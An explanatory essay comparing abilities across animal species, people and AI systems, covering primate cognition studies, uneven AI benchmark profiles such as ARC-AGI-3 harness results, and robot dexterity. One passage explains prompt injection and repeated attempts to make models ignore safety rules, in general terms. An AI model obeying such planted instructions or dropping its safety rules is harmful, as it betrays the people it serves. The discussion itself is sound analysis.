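| Animals | Remembering places | Using tools |
|---|---|---|
| Three birds | 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Three monkeys | 30, 40, 50 | 60, 70, 80 |

Within each species, scores on the place and tool tasks are perfectly correlated, so an animal that is better at one is also better at the other. But the birds do better on the place task and the monkeys do better on the tool task, so neither species is better at both. Across all six animals, the correlation is −0.76.

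One species can also outscore another on two tests even when scores on those tests are negatively correlated within each species. Suppose three apes score 60, 70 and 80 on one test and 80, 70 and 60 on another, while three lemurs score 20, 30 and 40 on the first and 40, 30 and 20 on the second. Within each species, the better an animal does on one test, the worse it does on the other, but every ape beats every lemur on both.

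In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a general factor is a feature of a population sample and doesn't measure how general any one member is. Researchers don't always make this distinction. According to *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, recent work in comparative psychology explicitly likens differences in intelligence between people to differences between species.

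Some of the best evidence that species fall on a common scale, at least among primates, comes from a 2011 study by Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland. They collected published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. Species with more reports of one behaviour tended to have more reports of the others, even after the researchers adjusted for how much scientists had studied each species.

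*A Modular Mind?* reanalysed the scores of individual animals from seven primate species on 17 tasks, which covered memory, self-control and two kinds of physical reasoning. Some species being better overall explained 17% of the variance, and species being better in particular areas explained an equal share. A single ranking therefore describes only part of how these primates differ. One set of tests can suit all seven species because they are close relatives with similar hands and eyes, but it would be much harder to design a fair test for a monkey, a nutcracker and a trout.

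### Apes, children and information capacity

Esther Herrmann and colleagues published the best-known direct comparison of apes and children in 2007. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved or choosing the larger of two amounts. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

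| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

If children simply had more general intelligence than chimpanzees, they should have been ahead on the physical tasks too. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills, which let children learn from the people around them and develop other abilities later. When Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, the monkeys did about as well as the great apes, despite having much smaller brains.

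The social results may partly reflect differences in how the children and apes were raised and tested. The children had grown up in human families and took instructions from their own species, while the apes lived in sanctuaries and had to read a human's gestures. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* argues that researchers comparing species make almost no attempt to match their samples, and seldom use similar procedures when one of the species is human. A fairer test would include apes with long experience of people, or children who had to interpret an unfamiliar animal's gestures.

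In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in a single quantity, the amount of information that a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They reject the idea that a special social skill sets humans apart. Their evidence includes large differences on simple tasks. In one kind of experiment, animals had to find food by choosing the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 attempts to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed about 203. In another comparison, people learned more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours, but baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

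More capacity can also produce new kinds of thought. If a learner can hold only two or three items of the sequence ABAB, it sees AB or ABA, and neither shows that a pair is repeating. Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model that looked for the shortest rule that would generate a sequence. For short sequences, no rule was shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could do no better than memorise it. The model began to find useful rules only once it could hold more than four or five items.

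They see the same limit in language. In one study, a child and a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee, both began training with a keyboard of symbols at three months old. Over nine months of testing from age two, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood the difference between putting water in the coke and putting coke in the water, so he could use word order. But he had trouble with requests such as giving someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes, which required him to keep more in mind.

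Herrmann's results are hard to explain with this theory. If two-and-a-half-year-old children have more capacity than chimpanzees, they should also do better on physical tasks, unless those tasks demand less capacity. If the two have similar capacity, capacity can't explain why the children do better on social tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that social learning is more demanding because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. Researchers could test this with social and physical tasks that require animals to remember the same number of things for the same length of time.

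The capacity theory also doesn't provide a complete ladder. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly and might differ by type of information, such as social information and information about objects. They make no claim about differences within a species, and they say that no single definition of intelligence fits every species because each has its own specialisations.

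### Chimpanzee memory for numerals

Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, appeared to have found a memory test that chimpanzees win, which would be an important exception if human memory is generally better than chimpanzee memory. They taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the final test, five numerals appeared in random positions for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the right order. At 210 milliseconds, there is too little time to look around the screen. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

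A young chimpanzee named Ayumu got about 79% right on a memory test when numerals were shown for 210 milliseconds, and his accuracy hardly changed when they were shown for longer. Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter, and none came close to his score at 210 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees had a better working memory for numerals than human adults. However, this comparison included only one of the three young chimpanzees, Ayumu, who was the best of them. His mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

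Ayumu had also practised far more than the students, who had no practice. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a year of training with four 50-attempt sessions a week, or about 10,000 attempts. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two other students with five numerals for 300 blocks of 50 attempts, or 15,000 attempts. They practised with the numerals shown for 650 milliseconds, but still scored 93% and 97% when the time was cut to 210 milliseconds.

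These studies don't compare the two species on exactly equal terms either. The students may have had more training on the task than Ayumu, and they had known their numbers since childhood. But the studies remove the reason for thinking his score was beyond human ability. People do worse than a highly trained chimpanzee when they haven't practiced, but some do better after enough practice.

The task may not measure working memory alone. When Cook and Wilson covered the numerals with a pattern, which disrupts the image that briefly lingers after something disappears, the students' scores dropped to 77% and 81.5%. The students had apparently been reading some of the numerals from that image. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2021) think that Ayumu may have relied on something similar. They estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working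 memory, compared with about seven for people. Part of their evidence is that around a quarter of the chimpanzees at Bossou, in Guinea, never learn to crack nuts, which requires combining a nut, a stone anvil and a stone hammer.

That estimate may be too low. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours* reports that 13 zoo chimpanzees searched containers for food and had to remember where they had already looked. Some remembered at least their last four choices. The chimpanzees didn't use the search strategies that help people with such tasks, so a person could do better overall without being able to hold more items in mind. The chimpanzee evidence supports a human lead on most memory tasks, though the size of that lead is uncertain. The nutcrackers are still better evidence against a single ladder than Ayumu is.

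### Profiles of animal consciousness

People often assume that a more intelligent animal is also more conscious. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, argue that no single scale ranks species as more or less conscious. They propose giving each species a profile with five dimensions:

- Perceptual richness is how much detail an animal consciously perceives, which can differ between its senses.
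- Evaluative richness is how varied and finely graded its good and bad feelings are.
- Integration at a time is how far its experiences at any moment belong to a single point of view.
- Integration across time is how far it experiences a continuous stream, including memories of the past and plans for the future.
- Self-consciousness is its awareness of itself as distinct from the rest of the world.

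A dog might have a richer conscious experience of smell than a person but a less developed sense of the distant future. Ranking two species overall would again require weights, unless one matched or exceeded the other on every dimension, and researchers are far from measuring the five dimensions precisely. In *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to the crow family and call their answer speculative.

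Ability tests are an uncertain guide to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Researchers often look for consciousness in animals by testing working memory, attention or learning. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* points out that such tests often require long training and may not fit an animal's natural behaviour, and that consciousness may have evolved independently of advanced thinking. Passing a test may be evidence that an animal is conscious, but failing is only weak evidence that it isn't, and neither result shows how much pain the animal feels when injured.

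Moral status, or how much a being's interests count for its own sake, is a separate question. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Most people already apply this to one another, and wouldn't give a child less pain relief than an adult because the child had a worse memory. Shelly Kagan, however, argues in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that beings with more sophisticated minds have a higher moral status. Peter Singer holds that equal suffering counts equally, whatever the species, but that killing a being with hopes and plans for its future can be worse than killing one without them. On his view, evidence that nutcrackers think about their own future would be relevant to how wrong it is to kill one, but their score on a memory test would not.

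## Human abilities that AI systems lack, and whether the gaps last

An AI system can match people on many tasks and still fail at others that most people find easy. Doing well at ninety tasks out of a hundred is good evidence about the other ten only if the same abilities make someone good at all of them. This is roughly true of people, so an employer can learn something general from an exam result. The inference is much less safe for AI systems, because the general factor in their test scores describes how models differ from one another and doesn't reflect weaknesses they all share.

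### When the weakest ability catches up

By the time an AI system with an uneven profile reached the human average in its weakest ability, its other abilities would already be above average. It would therefore skip the stage people often imagine, in which AI is about as capable as a person before it becomes more capable.

In the worked example of the jaggedness index, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 human standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles. Equal gains on both would have put it 3.01 above the average in mathematics by the time it reached the average on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro instead gained 1.49 on the puzzles and only 0.30 in mathematics, partly because a perfect score on the mathematics test is 2.50 standard deviations above the average. Even so, it was 2.29 above the average in mathematics when it became the first of these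 models to pass the human average on the puzzles.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, a British government body, describes larger gaps. The institute tested models on open-ended biology questions on which experts scored 38%. By 2025, the best models exceeded this baseline by up to 60%, for a score of about 61%. But the most advanced models of mid-2025 completed only a little over 40% of software tasks that take an expert more than an hour. If a later model matched the experts on software, it would presumably still outperform them in biology.

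The argument depends on strong abilities not declining while weak ones catch up, but sometimes they do decline. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes tests by Artificial Analysis in which GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning about long documents. Still, for a system to be merely human-level at everything, all its strengths would have to fall to the human average just as its last weakness rose to that level.

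The statement that AI is "not yet human-level" can be true because of a single remaining weakness, even if AI systems are already better than people at nearly all work.

### Where the gaps stood at the end of 2026

The table gives recent results for five kinds of ability. Some of the tests have no published human score, and two of the results are from 2025.

| Ability | Test | People | AI | Date of AI result |
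|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | Reading analog clocks (ClockBench) | About 90% | 66.7% | September 2026 |
| Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment | ARC-AGI-3, standard test software | People have solved every game | 62.7% | September 2026 |
| Long computer tasks | Using ordinary programs (OSWorld) | About 72% | 66.3% | 2025 |
| Learning on the job | Storing long-term memories | 10 points, by definition | 0 points (GPT-5) | 2025 |
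| Reliability | Spreadsheet questions, correct on all five attempts | No figure | 62.5% | November 2026 |

Vision is the clearest remaining gap on tests that don't require a body. Toner points out that in 2024 the best models correctly answered about half of a set of doctorate-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice. Models have since become much better at reading clocks, but people still score much higher on ClockBench and on Elorian's visual reasoning test.

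AI systems may already operate computers as well as people do. Stanford HAI reports that the best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within 6 percentage points of human performance. Several generations of models have come out since then.

Learning on the job is harder to test. A new employee is usually much better at the work after six months, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed between releases, so it can carry forward only what it or the surrounding software saves. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory is an old result, and newer systems can keep notes. In the robot benchmark that Laurente-Ticong describes, each model had five practice runs per task to develop strategies and save instructions before it faced new room layouts and lighting. This tests learning from practice, but only over a short period. Testing six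 months of learning would take six months per model, and by then the developer would probably have released a replacement.

*OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's reliability figure. Models had to answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to about 91%. It would be 62.5% if the model always failed the remaining questions, and users could then learn which kinds of question not to give it. It would be about 91% if every question were equally hard and each attempt independent (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625), and any answer might then be wrong. Human analysts make mistakes too, and without their scores on the same questions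 nobody can say how large the gap between them and the model is.

Other gaps have closed. In 2022, models did consistently worse than experts on UK AISI's biology questions, but they overtook the experts in early 2024. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores kept by the foundation behind the ARC puzzle tests, shows GPT-6.2 scoring 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. People with no training can solve all of that test's puzzles. A year earlier, the winner of a public competition that required programs to run very cheaply scored only 24%.

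### ARC-AGI-3 and the 99.9% score

The gap on ARC-AGI-3 shrank faster than any other in the table. Its games come without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, tried the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

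When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% and that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

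These are four of the official scores from ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses of its own, each at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model remembers between steps and which tools it can use. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed.

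| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same trained model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. On the games it solved both ways, it was also about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter and used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). So the model was able to learn the rules, and most of its shortfall on the Standard harness came from losing track of its own earlier work.

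The two settings that OpenAI switched on for GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar effect. In one game described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model on the official list had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with them on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without each company's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

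Both sides have a point, because the two harnesses suit different comparisons. Comparing 62.7% with 7.8% is the right way to judge how much better GPT-6 Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web notes that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes a change of model with a change of harness. The adapter score is the better guide to which tasks a company could give the system, since any developer can use the features behind it.

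The adapter is arguably fairer for comparisons with people, because a person playing the games remembers what they were thinking a move ago and doesn't have to reconstruct it from notes. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Astra's lower score with that harness reveals a fairly narrow weakness in deciding what to write down for later.

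People have solved every game, but most individuals did not solve all of them. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. If the same were true of the unpublished games used for the official scores, Astra would be ahead of the average tester even with the Standard harness. As with the four-axis results on abstract puzzles, the comparison with people depends on which people and conditions one chooses. Astra's lead is clearer with the adapter. At its maximum setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

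Once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models that solved the games to need many more actions than people. By late November, ARC Prize listed models from three companies above 97%. The gap has closed for the best systems but not for AI models in general. Inkling 2 Small, released that month, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

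ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. Few jobs are like the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, and in which the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### Why some abilities lag behind

One explanation for the unevenness is that some work is much easier to check. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. A computer can check a mathematical answer or run a program in seconds, so the model can practise millions of times. Toner contrasts this with business strategy, where results may take years to appear, and with planning a child's summer around camp dates, reviews and where the child's friends are going. Planning a summer isn't intellectually difficult, but writing a program to score the plan is hard.

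Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, centred his account of jaggedness on this in a 2025 essay on verifiability. He argued that ordinary software automates what a programmer can specify, while AI automates what a computer can verify. A model can practise a task well only if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and have them scored automatically. A wedding meets none of these conditions, but ARC-AGI-3 meets all three, which may help explain why scores on it rose so quickly.

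A model's training data also affects its profile. Karpathy has compared language models to ghosts because they begin by imitating human writing, whereas evolution selected animals for survival. People rarely write down how to tell that two lines cross, because sighted people already know, so a model trained mostly on text gets far more practice at explaining geometry than at looking at shapes.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, express this mathematically by treating training as a limited amount of effort divided among abilities. Suppose a developer puts 90 units of effort into mathematics and 10 into planning, and each unit raises the chosen ability by one point. If training one ability does not improve the other, mathematics gains 90 points and planning gains 10. If each unit also raises the other ability by half a point, the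 gains are 95 and 55. The same division of effort then produces a difference of 40 points instead of 80.

Shu and Wei conclude that a larger budget with the same narrow goals does not necessarily remove the unevenness, and that adding goals for neglected abilities can revive them. They ran no experiments, and their main theorem follows quite directly from the assumption that each ability improves roughly in proportion to the effort it receives. The most useful part of their work is the amount of spillover between abilities, which researchers could measure by training one copy of a model on programming alone.

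Some work depends on information that nobody has written down. Programmers can give a model an entire code base, which is already text. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward financial websites and partly outdated guidance documents, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether that person prefers an email or a call. Building an AI system for this job might be possible, but much of the effort would be useless at another university.

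This is partly the same problem of learning on the job. Toner's colleague presumably didn't know any of it on her first day. An AI system that could attend meetings, ask questions and remember the answers for months might learn the same things. It would still need permission to do so, and colleagues who would tell it which documents to ignore.

Adversaries create unevenness between settings rather than between skills. A scientist who uses a model to analyse data doesn't have to worry about anyone trying to mislead it, but an agent that reads web pages or customers' emails might encounter hidden instructions planted to take control of it, an attack called prompt injection. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working. That failure rate would be good if the failures were accidental, but an attacker who can try 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). People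 fall for tricks too, but an attacker can't usually try 200 versions on the same clerk before anyone notices.

UK AISI has measured progress on a related problem, how hard it is to make a model ignore its safety rules. For some kinds of request, this took experts 40 times as much effort with one model as with another released six months earlier. But the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. This suggests that models will be suitable for low-stakes public work well before they are suitable for military use, where the adversary may have a state's resources.

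Finally, much human work requires a body. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of the tasks in one simulated test of handling objects, but at only 12% of real household tasks. Results can be uneven even within physical work. In the robot benchmark in Laurente-Ticong's article, all nine models got full marks for steering a simulated humanoid robot through a warehouse, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, also got full marks on tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models put a total of five dishes in the rack. The robot sometimes got a box onto its shelf, but it did so by squeezing the box between its palms without using its fingers. Seven of the models broke a dish even though they had information that it was fragile.

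Driverless cars are an exception among machines that work in the physical world. By the time of Stanford HAI's report, Waymo provided about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, mostly in good weather and with people available to take over remotely. A car also has only a few controls, and it has to avoid objects rather than handle them.

Toner thinks that lacking a body will limit AI even at giving advice, because experienced laboratory scientists draw on decades of tinkering. There is now evidence against a strong version of this claim. UK AISI found that the best models, despite having no hands-on experience, were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments, perhaps because many common mistakes are well documented. But Toner was thinking of laboratories like her husband's, where researchers build their own parts and one instrument had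 a takeaway container taped to it. That instrument has no manual, so experience may matter more in such laboratories.

### Whether profiles will even out

Many people who follow AI expect these gaps to be temporary. They usually argue that AI systems will soon automate AI research and can then do whatever research is needed to fix their own weaknesses. Toner's extreme example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, and its line continues upwards to an automated AI researcher. A single line cannot represent a system that is as good as a professor at mathematics but as bad as a toddler with clocks.

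The argument about automated research doesn't depend on the chart. AI research is mostly code and text, a computer can check many of its results quickly, and it rarely involves an adversary or a physical object. It therefore avoids most causes of unevenness, so AI systems may become good at it while still bad at other things. They could then design better training for those things. Recent progress also supports optimism, since developers went from 0.50% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in only six months.

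However, faster research doesn't shorten the other work needed to improve an ability. Suppose fixing a weakness in programming takes 10 months of research, while fixing one in household work takes 10 months of research plus 20 months of collecting experience with real robots. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the programming fix takes one month and the household fix takes 21. The household fix then takes 21 times as long as the programming fix, up from three times as long. Automating AI research could therefore make profiles more uneven for a while, even if every ability improved sooner.

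Automated researchers might shorten the 20 months by building better simulations or finding ways for robots to learn from much less experience. People learn to load an unfamiliar dishwasher in minutes, so learning from so little experience must be possible in principle. The two sides should probably disagree mainly about how much of the delay research can remove, and there isn't much evidence about that yet.

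Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it may be very disruptive in the near future, but she objects to treating the end point as all that matters. She compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will certainly even out eventually, but some swirls stay very hot or very cold for a long time before then, and a molecule inside one of them is far from the average.

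The order in which abilities arrive affects who gains power and who loses work, and those people then influence what happens next. For example, AI systems might become good at finding security flaws long before they can help hospitals and water companies fix them. The reverse order would do much less harm. Toner concludes that people who hope to use AI to defend against cyberattacks or engineered diseases should work on those uses now, whereas they could wait for better models if all abilities improved together.

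She also expects some abilities to scale further than others. A company can run 100,000 copies of a model that writes good code, but it can't hold 100,000 meetings with the same supplier. This is why she has doubts about "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could replace any employee who works from home. Such systems may exist one day, but by then other uses of AI may already have transformed the companies that would use them.

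The order in which the gaps close matters less if the last closes within a few months of the first, because institutions would have little time to respond to any particular order. So far, the gaps have been closing at very different speeds. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed in about half a year, while clock reading improved greatly in a year but is still below the human level. Robots remain bad at most housework. This is good evidence for Toner's view of the next few years. It is weak evidence about whether any gap is permanent, but she doesn't claim that any is.

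### Whether lists of gaps are biased

A list of things that AI can't do gives a poor idea of how AI compares with people overall, because researchers look for tasks on which models fail. ARC Prize says its tests aim to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Stanford HAI says Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, was built to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. Such tests are useful because a test that every model passes can't measure progress, but they would not have been published if models had scored well on them at first.

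Suppose an AI system outscores people by an average of 5 points across 1,000 tasks, and the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On the 50 tasks where the system does worst relative to people, it will trail them by about 16 points on average. If researchers publish a list of those 50 tasks, readers who see only the list will think the system is well behind people overall.

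The same selection can make progress look faster than it is. If half the variance in those differences comes from luck on the day of the test, the same system will trail by only about 5 points when researchers retest it on the same 50 tasks, and two-thirds of the gap will have disappeared without any improvement in the system. Luck could explain part of a small gain on a test that researchers chose because one model did badly, but it can't explain a rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

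A list of gaps can also be biased in the opposite direction, by leaving out the areas where AI is weakest. Researchers prefer tests that a computer can mark, and developers can most easily train models on those tasks. Stanford HAI acknowledges that its comparisons cover only tasks that allow structured evaluation. Summer plans and relationships with suppliers rarely appear in benchmarks, and physical abilities such as touch, movement and smell are easy to omit for the same reason.

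It would help to know how long researchers now need to find a task that most people can do and no model can. If it took a year rather than an afternoon, there might be few such tasks left, at least among those done on a screen. ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and self-improving AI systems as subjects for its next tests. Most people would find those hard too, which may mean that simple puzzles no longer separate people from the best models.

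A fairer list would start from what people do. Researchers could contact several thousand people at random moments, record what each was doing, and only then test whether an AI system could do it. They would have to judge many of the results by hand and would need a robot for some tasks. But the sample would not be biased towards tasks that a model had already failed or whose answers a computer could mark.

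## Animal abilities that a human-level AI might lack

An AI system could pass every test on a list of what people do at random moments and still be unable to track a stranger by scent, because people can't do that and it would never be on the list. Dogs follow trails that are hours old, honeybees fly for kilometres on a few milligrams of sugar, and desert ants run straight home across bare ground after a long, winding search for food. An AI can reach human level without any of these abilities, whether "human-level" means the level of the average person, an expert or the best person alive. Humanity as a whole does have some of them, but mostly through the animals and machines that people use.

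### Three ways to have an ability

There are three ways to have an ability: doing the task oneself, building a device that does it, and getting another creature to do it. People cannot fly unaided, for example, but they can build aircraft. To find explosives in a suitcase, one could sniff the suitcase, design a chemical sensor or use a dog.

A device for a task may take decades to design, but a factory can then make thousands of copies. People can instead get an animal to do the task without understanding how it does it. They hunted with dogs for millennia before anyone knew that smells were molecules. But the animal has to be willing, or its natural behaviour has to be useful already. Beekeepers put hives in orchards, and the bees pollinate the trees without instruction. The researcher Katja Grace has listed many jobs that ants could do for people, but ants are harder to employ because nobody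 can explain the jobs to them.

An AI system has the same three options. A language model with no sensors can't smell anything, but it could help design a sensor, or email a company that hires out detection dogs. Which options count depends on the question. Hiring a dog doesn't count, for example, if the question is whether an AI would still need dogs.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, in its best-known form, is that it is fairly easy to give computers an adult's performance at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The usual explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection has been refining animals' ability to see, move and escape predators for more than 500 million years, while people have done written arithmetic for only a few thousand. People use the older skills without conscious effort, so they don't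 notice how complicated those skills are. Marvin Minsky, another early AI researcher, thought that people were least aware of what their minds do best.

If this is right, an AI's worst abilities should be the ones that humans share with other animals. But people tend to remember the examples that fit, and nobody listed abilities in advance, dated when each evolved, and then checked which were hard for machines. Recent results in robotics are a somewhat fairer test, since running and handling objects are very old skills.

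### Robots that run and robots that tidy up

Animals still run short distances much faster than robots, though robots caught up with people in about a year. A cheetah named Sarah ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds at an event for Cincinnati Zoo in 2012. The winner of the 100 metres at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games took 21.50 seconds, according to Global Times' *Unitree’s H1 robot hits 10 m/s sprint speed*. In August 2026, a robot ran the distance in 9.39 seconds, ahead of Usain Bolt's 9.58, and ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026) reports a time of 8.86 seconds three days later. The best half-marathon time for robots fell from around 2 hours 40 minutes to 50 minutes 26 seconds, compared with a human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds in Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026).

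The robot that ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds then hit a padded barrier and fell over. Dennis Hong, a roboticist in Los Angeles, thought the speed impressive but said the harder questions were whether robots could stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes. Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, points out that running fast on a known course is much easier for a machine than folding laundry. One company had lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres before the games. A dog may not be able to match the robot's record on a purpose-built track, but it can chase a rabbit through a wood it has never visited.

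Robots are much worse at using their hands than at moving around. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed what robots could do without human control in early 2026. One robot unlocked a door with a key about five times slower than a person, and its developer hadn't shown that it could open any other door. They explain that moving around is easier because a robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without trouble, but can't be that far off when it reaches for a glass.

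*PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports more recent results, from November, for control programs in simulation. The researchers tested the programs on hidden layouts before and after a round of improvement.

| Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking bowls | 0% | 86.4% |
| Fastening screws | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| Plugging in a charger | 11.4% | 22.7% |
| Inserting a key | 0% | 18.2% |
| Storing a laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |

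Some of these skills improved very quickly, while others barely improved. Real robots would probably do worse, since the simulator supplied the programs' depth readings.

In an unfamiliar home, a robot has to handle variety as well as be precise. In September 2026, the American company Figure published a test of its humanoid robot in 30 homes where it had collected no data. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure gave no credit for a partly finished task and counted a trial as a failure if a person stepped in for safety. The robot succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical system that hadn't first learned from Figure's recordings of people.

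The result is better than it may sound, because tidying the living room meant putting away 13 to 15 toys. A robot that handled each of 14 toys correctly 96% of the time would clear the whole room only 56% of the time (0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56). But the company reported the result itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the company's figures haven't been peer-reviewed.

Robots may be close to mastering laundry folding. Sunday Robotics claims that its robot folded laundry in new homes with 99.1% success, though News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) adds that vacuuming, fastening zips and making coffee were not yet reliable. Success is much rarer across a wide range of chores. Stanford HAI reports a 12% success rate, which eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces to BEHAVIOR-1K,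 a benchmark of 1,000 household activities. Because the benchmark is a simulation, it measures how well robots handle variety and long tasks more than how well they handle real cloth and crockery.

These results only partly fit the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox, which holds that older skills are harder to engineer. Running is ancient, yet engineers reached the human record within a few years of trying seriously. Robots have difficulty with recent tasks such as folding towels and plugging in chargers, where small errors cause failure and no two cases are quite alike. Folding a towel does rely on hands and eyes, which are old, but nearly every task uses some old skill, so defending the explanation this way makes it hard to test.

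### Tests modelled on animals

Some researchers have tested AI systems on the kinds of problems that psychologists give animals. In the Animal-AI Testbed, which grew out of *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), a player moves around a simulated arena looking for food. The food may be behind an obstacle, or the lights may go out before the player reaches it. The testbed has 900 tasks, made up of three versions of 30 tasks at each of ten levels.

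*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) reports that children aged six to ten did significantly better than the best systems from a public competition. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) lists three exceptions: retrieving food, keeping track of the surroundings in the dark, and judging quantities. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) compared language models with 59 children on 40 of the tasks, and the children again did better.

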